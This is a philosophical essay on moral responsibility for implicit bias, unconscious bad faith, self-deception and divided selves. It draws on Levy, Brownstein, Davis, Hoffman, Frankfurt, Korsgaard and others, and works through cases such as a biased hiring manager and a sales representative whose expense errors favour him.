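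Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict behaviour. King and Carruthers cite a 2013 review by Frederick Oswald and colleagues, which found the effects were minor. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues replied in 2015 that small effects add up over time and across large numbers of people. They also objected that the review included behaviour the tests were never expected to predict. For example, it used a test of stereotypes to predict whether people would approach or avoid someone. A larger review that Benedek Kurdi and colleagues published in 2019 found an average correlation of about 0.1, with wide variation between studies. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in how people behave (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). That could still matter to an employer with thousands of applicants, but a score is very little help in predicting how one manager will behave.

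The evidence that discrimination happens is much stronger. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names that sounded either white or African American. About one in 10 CVs with white-sounding names led to an interview invitation, compared with about one in 15 of the others. But as Whitaker points out, the experiment could not distinguish openly prejudiced employers from those who did not know that a name had influenced them.

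### Do people know about their implicit biases?

People seem to know more about their implicit attitudes than the word "implicit" suggests. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants to predict their own results on Implicit Association Tests about five social groups. Their predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though their stated attitudes toward these groups often did not match their scores. In 2023 Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi confirmed that people can predict their results, using far more participants and topics. Madva, in *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*, concludes from such evidence that people are aware of their biases, but often only partly and without being able to put them into words.

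Madva compares a bias to a mood and argues that partial awareness makes people partly responsible. A father who comes home irritable may not think "I am in a bad mood", but he has some sense that everything is annoying him, which gives him a reason to hesitate before shouting at his son about a dropped spoon.

People who can predict their result on a bias test may still not know how the bias affects their decisions. Brownstein (2015), in *Attributionism and Moral Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, reads the research as showing that people often know the content of their implicit attitudes, usually as a gut feeling, but often do not know how these attitudes affect their behaviour. He adds that the same is true of attitudes they openly hold, as it was of the students who disliked the cold teacher. This suggests that real managers would often feel some unease about the applicants they mark down.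 They would still not meet Levy's condition, because they could feel uneasy about an applicant without knowing that the unease had lowered his score by a point, but they would have less excuse for not looking into it.

### Are implicit attitudes part of the self?

Another of Levy's arguments for excusing people depends on what implicit attitudes are like. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post by Levy for a philosophy blog, argues that they are neither beliefs nor simple links between ideas. People will pay more for clothing that a celebrity they like has worn, but less if someone has washed it since. A simple link cannot easily explain this, because people like laundry too. They seem to be reasoning, without realising it, that washing removes something of the celebrity. But implicit attitudes also fail to respond to information that would change a belief. In one experiment,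 a label reading "not poison" bothered people because the process behind their reaction did not register the word "not". Levy calls such states patchy endorsements, because they represent the world as being a certain way but respond to only some kinds of evidence.

In a second post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy grants that people can control what they do without being aware of how. A witty person may be surprised by her own joke, but she still controls her jokes because they reliably suit the conversation. But when bias leads a man to choose a less qualified male candidate over a woman, his choice is sexist because the process behind it failed to respond to her better qualifications. Levy argues that such failures are too widespread for the man to control the sexism of his choice.

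This argument depends on how patchy the attitudes are. Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, objects that Levy needs every implicit attitude to be less responsive than any belief, when the two overlap. Some people's beliefs about their own children, for example, survive almost any evidence. King and Carruthers describe a theory on which stereotypes are beliefs, of the same general kind as "mosquitoes bite". Most people agree with that sentence although only female mosquitoes bite. They are slower to agree with a stereotype about people, because they also want to be fair and to avoid criticism. In support, King and Carruthers note that people's stated attitudes come closer to their implicit ones when they have to answer quickly or while doing something else.

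Brownstein accepts most of Levy's account of how implicit attitudes work but denies that it excuses anyone. Like Sripada, he holds that the deep self consists of a person's cares, which may conflict. He argues that biased behaviour typically reflects these cares and is therefore attributable to the person, though he does not equate having an implicit bias with being a racist. His analogy is a subway passenger who treads on people's toes while pushing through the carriage to his favourite spot. The passenger may not know he has trodden on anyone, and may even have tried not to, but a bystander could rightly think him a jerk.

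The passenger is an imperfect comparison. He knows he is pushing through a crowd, which is already inconsiderate, so Levy could hold him responsible for the pushing, whereas the manager believes she is doing nothing inconsiderate. Still, Brownstein's agreement with Levy about the psychology helps to show that they disagree about what counts as expressing oneself, which no further experiment on reaction times could settle. Levy thinks an attitude expresses who someone is only if she has been able to weigh it against the rest of her outlook, while Brownstein thinks it can reveal part of what she cares about even if the rest of her would reject it.

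Robin Zheng proposes separating attributability from accountability. On her view, biased behaviour is often not attributable to people who would reject the bias on reflection, so it would be wrong to condemn their character. But they can still be accountable for it, in that others can require them to repair the harm and help prevent more. Others can make these demands without resentment. Brownstein's argument leaves open whether people are accountable for biased behaviour, so he and Zheng disagree mainly about attributability. Zheng's proposal is attractive because an applicant who has unfairly lost a job has a claim on the manager whatever the manager's deep self is like, though the proposal doesn't settle whether the applicant may resent the manager.

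### Does calling a bias unconscious reduce blame?

Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe investigated in 2010 how ordinary people judge such cases. They gave 92 students at the University of North Carolina a story about someone who unfairly disadvantages African Americans. In one story, for example, John decides on promotions at a large company. Each student read one of three versions:

- John has a "sub-conscious dislike" of African Americans. He is unaware of it and would reject it if he knew.
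- John is aware of a gut feeling of dislike. He rejects it but has difficulty controlling it.
- John says that people should be treated equally but sometimes denies African Americans promotions unfairly. The story gives no explanation.

The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with four statements about whether John was responsible, blameworthy, accountable and deserving of punishment. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score. Students held John less responsible when he was unaware of his dislike than when he knew about it. If awareness made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Students judged John about as harshly when he struggled with a conscious dislike as when his behaviour had no explanation. The version a student read accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in the scores. A second experiment with another 92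 students found the same pattern, with the version accounting for 19 per cent of the variation.

In the second experiment, the researchers also examined why students who read about the unconscious dislike blamed John less. These students felt less anger and thought he had less control over his bias, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how far they thought the discrimination reflected the kind of person he was. Their leniency therefore fits Levy's claim about control better than his claim about expression. But the researchers could not tell whether students blamed John less because they thought he lacked control, or said he lacked control because they had already decided to blame him less. The combined score also does not show whether students thought him unfair but undeserving of punishment, the distinction Watson and Zheng want to draw.

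Judgements like these are evidence about how people blame one another. They count against the claim that ordinary practice treats awareness as irrelevant, and they suggest that an employer accused of discrimination would benefit from calling the bias unconscious. But they cannot show that the unaware John deserves less blame. The students may have been responding to something that usually goes with awareness, such as the ability to do better. Shepherd (2020) observes that philosophers have not settled why consciousness seems so important for responsibility, and the survey does not answer that question.

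Levy distrusts all intuitions about implicit bias, including those that support his view. He thinks they developed to respond to beliefs and desires, so they are likely to be wrong when an implicit attitude explains what someone did. He recommends working out a theory of responsibility first, then applying it mechanically, however odd the results. This is reasonable advice about surveys, but the argument still relies on intuitions. We accept theories that require control or expression partly because they imply sensible verdicts on cases such as Parks.

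### What the manager needed to know

The manager gave the applicant a six and does not know that she would have given him a seven if he had belonged to another group. Under Levy's condition, she is therefore not directly responsible for discriminating against him.

King and Carruthers would disagree. A hiring decision involves much more than one hidden association, and they think a person can be blameworthy for misjudging a good candidate because of a bias. They compare a rushed interviewer who turns down a Black candidate because he "doesn't feel right" with one who decides on reflection that he doesn't want Black people in his company. The second is worse, but they blame both. Their view needs some support from the attributionists. A manager might also misjudge a letter because she had a headache, and nobody would call that discrimination. The biased misjudgement is a moral fault because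 of the reluctance behind it, so King and Carruthers have to show that the reluctance reflects on her even though she can't see it.

Levy's condition is easier to meet than a requirement that the agent be able to detect her motive by reflection. Suppose a colleague shows the manager her averages, and she accepts that she has been scoring one group unfairly. She may still find no reluctance when she searches her feelings. But she now knows what is wrong with her scoring, so Levy can hold her responsible if she continues.

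Even before that, she could be indirectly responsible. Levy accepts that people who discover their implicit attitudes may then be obliged to do something about them, and can be responsible if they don't. He doubts that watching oneself for bias helps, and says it can make things worse. He prefers measures such as the screens some orchestras use to hide musicians at auditions, which led those orchestras to hire many more women.

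This kind of responsibility must begin with something she knew. King and Carruthers point out that if we blame a person for forgetting a birthday because she failed to set a reminder, we must then explain why she is to blame for forgetting the reminder. If the manager read that her department's scores looked uneven and decided not to check her own, the explanation can stop there. If she never had any reason to suspect herself, then on Levy's view there is nothing to blame her for. The applicant could still ask her to score his file again, and Brownstein would still say that the six showed something about her. It is less clear whether he may also resent her, but resentment would be more reasonable if she had felt uneasy every time she opened a file like his and had never asked herself why.

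## Can someone act in bad faith without knowing it?

The manager could sincerely say that she never meant to discriminate. If people discover their intentions by looking into their own minds, her denial is strong evidence. Some writers hold instead that intent depends on what behaviour is organised to achieve, whatever the person feels at the time. On that view, her denial is only one piece of evidence, and a colleague who has looked at a year's scores might have better evidence.

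Much of the debate about this view took place between 2017 and 2023 on blogs and on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. It began with a disagreement about how to treat people in arguments.

### Soares and Hoffman on good intentions

In *Assuming Positive Intent*, the American researcher Nate Soares addresses friends who have begun to doubt that the people they argue with mean well. He claims that in small, high-trust communities, nearly everyone is trying to do good as they see it. He considers the ability to expect this of one another a valuable public good, because people who see each other as opponents can't look together for the source of their disagreement. Soares does not claim that good intentions lead to good results, and he thinks people can mean well while doing things that also raise their status.

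Soares admits that he used to suspect malice whenever someone did something he would only do maliciously. *We shouldn't assume bad intent from those we disagree with* (Morgan, 2025) describes a similar error in politics, motive attribution asymmetry, in which members of a group believe their rivals are driven by emotions opposite to their own. These errors are a good reason to be slow to accuse people. Soares also offered to bet that he could talk to anyone in a dispute among his friends and describe that person's intentions in a way that both the person and an impartial observer would agree with. But someone who misunderstands her own motives could easily agree with a mistaken description of them, and might convince the observer too.

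In *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), Benjamin Hoffman replied that Soares had overlooked a common kind of case, between wanting to do harm and merely causing it. A company may show customers two versions of an advertisement, keep the one that sells more, and repeat this many times without asking why the winning version works. The company is selecting for sales and not for truth, so Hoffman thinks it will end up making false claims even if nobody decides to mislead anyone.

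Hoffman had been criticising organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for misleading the public. Defenders assured him, in effect, that they had never secretly met and decided to lie. He answered that he didn't need to know their private thoughts, because anyone could see how they communicated in public.

Hoffman is too quick to infer the result from the company's method. If customers can easily check a claim, the advertisements that sell best may be fairly accurate, so we would have to compare them with the facts. But if they are repeatedly false in the company's favour, the fact that nobody decided to lie does not make the falsehoods an accident.

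### Davis on inferring intent from behaviour

In 2020 Zack Davis, another LessWrong author, generalised the idea. He argued that when behaviour systematically brings about outcomes that fit a recognisable set of preferences, something must be causing this. He called that cause algorithmic intent, whether or not the person is conscious of it. For example, a woman sorting her bookshelf will sort the books again if someone mixes them up while she is out of the room. We can predict this from her goal without knowing the order in which she will pick up the books.

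Davis applies the same reasoning to a father who wants to talk calmly with his teenage son but sometimes loses control and threatens him. If the father makes threats mainly when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, the outbursts don't look like random mistakes. By contrast, someone who forgets to carry the one when adding has no use for the wrong answer and will correct it as soon as someone points it out.

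In another of his examples, a player discovers a loophole in an online game, exploits it, and is outraged when the administrators call this cheating. The player only later remembers telling teammates not to mention it to the administrators. The player had acted like someone who knew the administrators would object, but could still deny knowing this with complete sincerity.

Davis's argument shows that reliable success has a cause, but the cause need not be a motive. One reader objected that pale skin helps people make vitamin D, yet nobody is pale because he intends to get more of it. Another reader replied with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which we should attribute goals to something only when doing so predicts its behaviour much better than knowing how it works. This answers the objection about skin colour, but it can still lead us to mistake outside pressure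 for a motive. If an accounts office sends back every claim that looks too low, staff will submit high claims as reliably as if they wanted the money. We might predict their behaviour well by assuming that they do, until the office changes its rule.

### Does bad faith have to be deliberate?

Alexander Gordon-Brown, commenting on Hoffman's blog, thought that bad intent was a feeling by definition. He wanted to keep a word for deliberate deceit, as when a salesman sells someone insurance he knows they don't need. He also warned that extending a strongly negative term to new cases condemns them without an argument. Hoffman conceded that he should not have written as if good and bad faith were two ends of a single scale.

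In the LessWrong discussion of *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, one reader defined bad faith as deliberately trying to mislead. Hoffman answered that if a person's whole way of making decisions pushes others away from the truth when that is convenient, it is more like lying than ordinary error, even if he has never thought about it. Another reader proposed separating people who cooperate, people who are hostile, and people who pursue their own ends at others' expense. The advertiser belongs in the last group, since he doesn't want to hurt his customers but treats them as a means of making money.

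*Assume Bad Faith* (Davis 2023) defines bad faith more broadly, as having apparent reasons that differ from one's real ones. A soldier who waves a white flag and then fires acts in bad faith, while a soldier who attacks in uniform does not. Davis includes unconscious cases because bias and lying have much the same effect on a listener who only wants to know what to believe. If a man tells you that a green apple is red, you end up with the same false belief whether he is lying or looking through tinted glasses.

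Common usage favours the narrower definition. Dictionaries define bad faith as dishonesty or an intention to deceive, and on that definition nobody can act in bad faith unknowingly. The broader definition describes real cases, but people accused of bad faith will usually think they are being accused of lying. It is clearer to say that someone's stated reason was not what moved him, and to say what did. Davis similarly recommends discussing only whether a claim is true and, if that fails, suggesting a specific motive that the other person can dispute.

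### Hanson's public relations department

In *A Theory of Identity*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests why people might so often be unaware of their motives. He compares the conscious mind to the public relations department of a larger mind, which manages the story a person presents to others. A press officer who has heard only the official story can repeat it without lying, and cannot accidentally reveal anything else. 80,000 Hours' 2018 interview with Hanson, *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, takes its title from his claim.

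In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and Kevin Simler support the theory partly with evidence from other primates, which spend much longer grooming one another than hygiene requires. The time a species spends grooming is related to the size of its social groups, but not to how much fur it has. Hanson and Simler infer that grooming also helps primates show that they can be trusted.

This is good evidence about what grooming does for primates, but it does not show what any one monkey wants. Natural selection could have produced monkeys that enjoy grooming and want nothing more from it. Similarly, an evolutionary advantage in hiding selfish motives would not show that a particular person is hiding one. The older experiments on self-knowledge give Hanson only limited support, because the shoppers had little to gain by denying that the stockings' position had affected their choice.

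### Twenty errors in an expense claim

Suppose an auditor finds 20 errors in the expense claims of Martin, a sales representative. Nineteen are in Martin's favour and one costs him money. He is astonished and sincerely denies ever deciding to overclaim.

If each error were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of errors. All 20 errors favour Martin in one of these sequences, and exactly 19 favour him in another 20, because the one that costs him could be any of the 20. The probability of 19 or more is therefore

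(20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 21 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.00002,

or about one in 50,000.

This practically rules out even-handed error, unless the auditor picked Martin from a very large number of people because his record looked odd. Among 50,000 representatives who each made 20 even-handed errors, we would expect about one to have a record like his by chance.

But even-handed error is only one innocent explanation. The auditor may have searched only for overclaims. Or the expenses form may calculate every journey from head office, when Martin sets out from home and drives a shorter distance. In that case, one fault would have produced most of the errors, so they would not be independent.

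Another possibility is that Martin checks a claim only when the payment is smaller than he expected. Suppose he made 38 errors, 19 in each direction, and these checks lead him to find and correct 18 of the 19 that cost him money. That leaves 19 errors in his favour and one against him, although he was no more likely to make one kind than the other.

Like Hoffman's advertiser, Martin uses a method that favours him, without having decided to mislead anyone. This may be innocent, because someone who is short of money for the rent will notice a missing £40 more readily than an extra £40. But he may avoid looking at the larger payments because he would rather not return the money. In that case he has a motive for how he checks his claims, though perhaps not for how he fills them in.

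We cannot tell from the count alone which explanation is right. Suppose a wish for money, selective checking and a faulty form would each make 95 per cent of his errors favour him. The probability that at least 19 of 20 errors favour him would then be about 0.74 under each explanation.

### How to test for a motive

The employer could learn more by seeing what Martin does in different circumstances. It could look at his records of private journeys in the company car, where he pays more if he records a higher mileage. It could also install software that points out every mileage error before he submits a claim.

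| Explanation | Private journeys that Martin pays for | Software that points out mileage errors |
|---|---|---|
| He wants the extra money | His figures are too low | Mileage errors stop, but he starts to overclaim more for meals |
| He has a habit of rounding up | His figures are still too high | Mileage errors stop, and his other claims stay as they were |
| He notices only the errors that cost him | His first drafts err both ways, but his final figures are too low | Mileage errors stop, and his other claims stay as they were |
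| The accounts office sends back low claims | His figures err both ways | He enters the right mileage, then raises it when the office sends the claim back |

These predictions are rough. A man who wants extra money may be too frightened to move on to meals once he knows somebody is checking. Selective checking could also come from a wish for money, so the employer would need to see whether he keeps avoiding the larger payments after someone asks him to check everything. The employer could test for outside pressure by comparing him with other representatives. If everyone who deals with the same accounts office overclaims to the same extent, the office's rule is a better explanation than anything peculiar to Martin.

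Davis's test of whether a mistake resists correction needs similar care. In his later essay, he observes that people who are merely biased often give way to a good enough argument, while a conscious liar keeps lying until someone catches him. So if Martin stops as soon as he sees the list, he may still have had a motive. A wish for money might have influenced him only until he had to face it. But if he corrects the mileage, then overclaims for meals, and then for hotels after someone corrects the meals, his record is hard to explain without a motive.

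The manager's averages leave the same doubt, because a habit picked up from colleagues could produce the gap without any reluctance on her part.

### Prediction, protection and blame

As long as nothing changes, Martin's employer can predict that his next error will probably favour him without having a theory of his mind. But to predict how he will behave with a new form or a new accounts office, the employer needs to know why his errors favour him.

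Protecting a community from someone also requires knowing less about their motives than blaming them does. Soares emphasised this in 2023, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and effective altruists were arguing about whether its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had cynically exploited their movement or recklessly tried to do good. Soares thought that people who exploit a community seldom describe it to themselves that way, and usually have some story in which their conduct is justified. He suggested calling anyone who repeatedly harms others a malefactor, whatever their intentions, and advised communities to defend themselves against the pattern of harm. Bankman-Fried is an awkward example, because a jury convicted him later that year of fraud, which requires an intent to defraud.

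One reader answered Soares with a story about a racing cyclist who accepted a drink from a rival and then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. His team nearly expelled him, but someone talked to him first, and it seemed that he had not understood the customs of the sport. Knowing the cause can therefore help people choose a measure that works, and it matters more when the measure is severe. Martin's employer can have a second person check his claims, and can recover the overpayments, without deciding what motivated him. Dismissing him for dishonesty would do him much more harm and would require evidence that he was dishonest.

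Blame depends on what Martin was thinking or should have been thinking. A lawyer commenting on Hoffman's blog described four guilty states of mind in the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law. Martin would act purposely if he set out to take the money, and knowingly if he was aware that his claims were almost certainly too high. He would act recklessly if he was aware of the risk that his claims were wrong but made them anyway, and negligently if he was unaware of that risk but should have been aware of it. Hoffman suggested that courts mostly compare people with a reasonable person acting in good faith. The lawyer replied that for serious crimes a prosecutor must prove the defendant's own state of mind. That is generally right, though juries usually have to infer that state of mind from what the defendant did.

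If the form was faulty, Martin may not even have been negligent. If he never looked at the larger payments, the answer depends on why he didn't.

### Responsibility for self-deception

Martin may have avoided looking because he preferred not to know, in which case he was deceiving himself. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts whether his old ship is fit to carry emigrants. The shipowner talks himself out of his doubts by thinking of the ship's many safe voyages, watches it leave with sincere confidence, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

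The shipowner is easy to blame because he had doubts and stifled them. But the American philosopher Alfred Mele argues in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that people usually deceive themselves without trying to. Wanting something to be true makes a person more readily notice and remember evidence for it, so she comes to believe it even though it is false and her evidence as a whole does not support it. Levy argued in 2004 that if self-deception works like this, it is a kind of mistake, and we should not assume that self-deceivers are to blame. Ian DeWeese-Boyd replied in 2007 that self-deceivers often have enough control over their biased thinking to be responsible for failing to guard against it.

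Levy is right that self-deception does not by itself establish guilt. If Martin had no sign that his claims were wrong, only an attributionist could easily blame him, and only if the way he checked them showed too little concern for honesty. But self-deceivers often have some sign. If Martin felt briefly uneasy about a large payment and put the statement away unread, he is more like the shipowner. The player who told teammates to keep quiet about the loophole also knew enough at the time to be responsible, even if the player had forgotten this by the time the administrators complained.

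One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* argued that if good intentions always excuse people who hurt others for their own benefit, people will learn to convince themselves that their intentions are good. This is a good reason to make Martin repay the money and to check all his future claims, because he then gains nothing by not looking. It is a weaker reason to resent him, since resentment might make people more careful and still be unfair to someone who could not have known better. But once he has seen the auditor's list, he has every reason to check, and if he overclaims again next year, it will be much harder to excuse him on the grounds that he is surprised.

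## Does a responsible agent need a unified self?

An auditor who asks what Martin wanted assumes there is one answer. But people can want two incompatible things equally, which makes it harder to say what they wanted.

Suppose Ruth keeps the accounts for a block of flats and discovers that her brother, the caretaker, has taken £3,000 from the repair fund. She loves her brother, but she cares just as deeply about her neighbours, and has given up her evenings to help them for 20 years. She has never ranked the two. After losing sleep over it for a week, she alters the ledger to protect her brother, and the neighbours spend the winter with a broken boiler. Unlike the manager, Ruth knows her motive. But her equally deep care for the neighbours opposed it, so they might blame her fully, blame her less, or blame only the part of her that put her brother first.

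### Four kinds of unity

Philosophers who say that an agent must be unified may mean any of four things.

| Kind of unity | What it requires | A theory that needs it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent motives | What the agent most deeply wants does not conflict | Frankfurt's later theory, because a divided person has not settled which desire she stands behind |
| A common point of view for deliberation | The agent can weigh all her reasons together | Smith's theory of answerability, because asking why someone did one thing and not another assumes that she could weigh both |
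| One stream of consciousness | The agent has all her experiences at a given time together | Levy's theory comes closest, because she must be able to check what she is doing against everything she values |
| Continuity over time | Memory, intentions and character link the later person to the earlier one | Watson's theory of accountability, because demands and penalties come after the act |

Levy's account does not strictly require a single stream of experience, because its condition for responsibility concerns access to information. A second stream would matter only if facts in one could not reach values in the other.

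Ruth is unified except that her motives conflict. She weighed her brother against her neighbours, felt the conflict as one person, and will remember in spring what she did. Attributionists require the least unity for responsibility, though Arpaly and Schroeder think that consistent motives increase praise or blame.

### Frankfurt on wholeheartedness

Frankfurt developed his answer to Watson's regress objection in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) and "The Faintest Passion" (1992). A person is wholehearted about a desire when she stands behind it and nothing in her will resists it at the same depth. She does not need a further desire that approves of this. She only has to be satisfied. Millgram (2013) explains in *Segmented Agency* that being satisfied means not being disposed to change her state of mind. Because satisfaction is just the absence of such a disposition, she need not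 ask whether she is satisfied with being satisfied.

Wholehearted people can still have conflicting desires. In an essay from the 1970s, Frankfurt described a man who wants to see a film and also to go to a concert. He can rank the two, and if the film is sold out he will happily go to the concert. Another man wants to congratulate an acquaintance but notices that he also has a spiteful wish to hurt him. He rejects the spite altogether, rather than ranking it second as something to fall back on if he can't find the right words. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is similar, because he is wholeheartedly against a craving he can't resist.

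Ruth has neither ranked her cares nor rejected one of them. Frankfurt discusses a conflict like hers in the story of Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon loves both his daughter and his army, and each love is part of what makes him who he is. Frankfurt says that Agamemnon betrays himself whichever he gives up, and that in a sense the man he was no longer exists afterwards.

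This is a good account of why such conflicts are terrible for the person who has them. Frankfurt presents wholeheartedness mainly as a condition of freedom and of a good life, and it is most convincing in that role. As a condition of responsibility, it would excuse too much. Clytemnestra hates her husband Agamemnon for killing their daughter, and his love for the child does not seem to stop the killing from being his own act.

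### Korsgaard on acting as one agent

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that agents have to be unified in order to act, and that they become unified by acting. Her argument in "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989) begins with the fact that a person has one body. Ruth cannot both alter the ledger and leave it alone, so she has to settle the conflict. When she deliberates, she must also regard the choice as hers to make for reasons, rather than wait to see which desire is stronger.

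In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard borrows Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. On what she calls the combat model, a person's desires fight and she does whatever the winning desire directs. Korsgaard objects that the movement then comes from something in the person, not from the person herself. On her own model, desires are like proposals, and the person decides between them on a principle, as a city decides by following its constitution. A city that votes 51 to 49 to build a bridge has decided to build it, even though nearly half its citizens were opposed.

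Korsgaard also describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in, meets a friend who invites him for a beer, and leaves the noisy bar with a headache before he has drunk anything. At each step he does what he wants at that moment, but he accomplishes nothing because he never commits to anything for longer than the impulse lasts.

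Her account therefore requires a common point of view more than consistent motives. Ruth is more like the city than like Jeremy. She considered both sides and decided, so the decision was hers, however close it was.

Wrongdoing is harder for Korsgaard to explain. She argues that the principles that unify an agent are ultimately moral, which implies that an agent who acts badly is less unified. She accepts that action is a matter of degree, and that a bad action is a defective action, as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. But if cruel acts are less fully the agent's own, crueller people would seem to deserve less blame. JoJo, the dictator's son, tortures people without any inner conflict, and it is hard to see what unity he lacks. One can accept Korsgaard's point about deliberation without accepting that only morality can unify a person.

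### Sripada's mosaic self

Sripada rejects the demand for consistent motives and prefers a mosaic conception of the deep self, on which a person's cares can conflict even at the deepest level. On a homogeneous conception, two cares can never really conflict, so if they seem to, one of them must not truly be the person's own. Believing two things one knows to be incompatible is irrational, but caring about two such things is not. Sometimes a person ranks these cares and sometimes she is torn between them, but both belong to her.

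This is partly an argument against building the deep self from a person's judgements about what to do. Someone who judged both that protecting her brother was best and that it wasn't would be confused. Ruth cares about two things and can protect only one of them, but she isn't confused.

An act might express such a self in two ways. On what Sripada calls the wide approach, the act must fit the person's overall stance, which we find by adding up all her cares. On the narrow approach, which he defends, the act need only express one care. In his example, Jeeves nearly always defers to his disagreeable boss, but after one insult too many he angrily tells the boss to back off. This is out of character, but if Jeeves also cares a little about being treated with respect, the outburst still expresses his self. If a mental disorder had put him in a blind rage with no basis in anything he cared about,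 he would be less responsible or not responsible at all.

The narrow approach also helps distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. A dieter who eats the cake may care deeply about her health and still have a self-indulgent streak. On this view, giving in expresses that streak, whereas a compulsive act expresses nothing she cares about.

Ruth's case gives Sripada a stronger argument than his own examples do. Suppose we count her care for her brother as 10 points in favour of altering the ledger and her care for the neighbours as 10 points against. Her overall stance is then 10 − 10 = 0. On the wide approach, neither altering the ledger nor leaving it alone and reporting her brother would express her self, so she would not be responsible for either. That is absurd, since she thought hard about both and each mattered to her. On the narrow approach, she is responsible whichever she does.

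### Millgram on segmented agents

Millgram doubts that unity is even a good ideal. He mainly criticizes Michael Bratman's theory, which he considers the best version of the mainstream view. Bratman thinks that long-term policies unify a person over time. A policy is an open-ended plan, such as a hiring committee's decision to ignore applicants' current rank. Some policies concern what a person will count as a reason. For Bratman, a desire is truly hers if one of these policies gives it a role in her deliberation and none of the others conflicts with that policy.

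Millgram objects that people would seldom meet this condition. Children copy policies from parents, friends and television, and there is no reason to expect those policies to agree. More importantly, human beings survive by specialising in one way of life, then in another when circumstances change. He imagines a German-Jewish professor in the 1930s whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. Under all three, he should stay. If the professor abandons them and flees, he is not acting on any policy, but he is thinking for himself as well as anyone ever does.

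A defender of Bratman could say that the professor revises one policy by relying on another, and could eventually replace them all this way. Millgram replies that nobody can have a well-considered policy for what she cannot anticipate. He concludes that human agency is segmented. A person's policies may form a consistent system within one job or period of life, but there need not be a larger system that connects it to the next. While moving between them, she may have to remind herself that an old habit is no longer her policy, so dissatisfaction with oneself is often a good sign.

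This is a serious objection to making wholeheartedness a condition of acting as oneself. It has less force against Korsgaard's point about deliberation, because the professor still has to consider his situation from one point of view when he decides to leave. Millgram also doubts that theories about which desires are really ours can explain responsibility. If a guest is rude and blames the drink, other people need to be able to check the excuse, but they cannot inspect the upper levels of his desires. Ruth's neighbours have the same difficulty, since they can find out whether she helped them for 20 years but not how close she came to deciding to tell them.

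### Roelofs on "we" in place of "I"

If a common point of view is what matters, that point of view might not have to belong to one individual. Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, imagines Alfie and Bettie, who use brain implants to become "hyper-married". They stop thinking of themselves as two individuals and think only of what "we" should do, treating their two bodies much as other people treat their two hands.

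Many philosophers believe that a rational agent needs the concept "I". Tyler Burge, for example, points out that when I find a mistake in my own reasoning I simply change my mind, whereas I have to persuade other people to change theirs. To understand reasoning, I need some way to mark which thoughts I can correct directly. Roelofs argues that "we" could do this and the other jobs of "I" if the agents stood in four relations:

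- Each can move the other's body as directly as her or his own.
- Each can revise the other's beliefs directly, by giving reasons and not by force.
- Each automatically has the gist of the other's evidence.
- They have the same ultimate reasons for acting, which may require extreme closeness and an agreement that each may make promises and sacrifices on the other's behalf.

For example, Bettie thinks that they don't need bread. Alfie knows that they do, and his correction changes her mind at once. She then decides that they should buy some, and Alfie's body walks to the bread aisle because it is nearer the shop. If someone asks Alfie why he is doing this, he may not know whether he or Bettie is doing it, but he can say that either way the reason is that they need bread. Answerability seems to require only that he can give this reason.

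The American philosopher Carol Rovane would say that Alfie and Bettie have become a single agent with two bodies, because she thinks there is one agent wherever there is one rational point of view. Roelofs thinks that the couple is an agent and that Alfie and Bettie are still agents too. If the couple stole the bread, Rovane could regard locking up Alfie as restraining part of the thief. On Roelofs's view, Alfie is still an agent himself, so we would also need to say why he in particular deserves to be locked up. The example makes it plausible that answerability depends on how reasons and decisions are connected, and not on having a sense of oneself as an individual, but it does not show how to divide the blame.

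Roelofs adds that if such agents are possible, ordinary people might be made of smaller agents without knowing it, though showing that they are would take much more than this argument.

### Goals that compete for control

Some psychologists describe people in similar terms. In "The Selfish Goal" (2014), Julie Huang and John Bargh propose that a person's behaviour depends on whichever goal is most active at the time. An active goal, conscious or not, changes what she notices and how she evaluates it. These changes favour completing the goal and may not serve her other interests. Huang and Bargh call goals selfish by analogy with Richard Dawkins's selfish genes. On this model, a person behaves inconsistently because different goals are active at different times, and no central self has to direct those goals.

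An experiment that Bargh published with two colleagues in 2008 shows what they have in mind. Participants watched a recorded job interview, which some believed was for a job as a waiter and others for a job as a crime reporter. During the interview another man interrupted, politely in one version and rudely in the other. The experimenters then unexpectedly asked participants what they thought of the man who interrupted. Those assessing a waiter preferred the polite man, while those assessing a crime reporter preferred the rude one. Apparently the second group was still looking for the toughness that suits a crime reporter, even in a man who wasn't applying for the job.

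If this is how people work in general, it is unclear what we would be blaming. Ruth's goal of protecting her brother cannot understand a complaint or apologise. And if Ruth herself is only the place where her goals compete, blaming her might seem as misguided as blaming a stadium for the result of a match.

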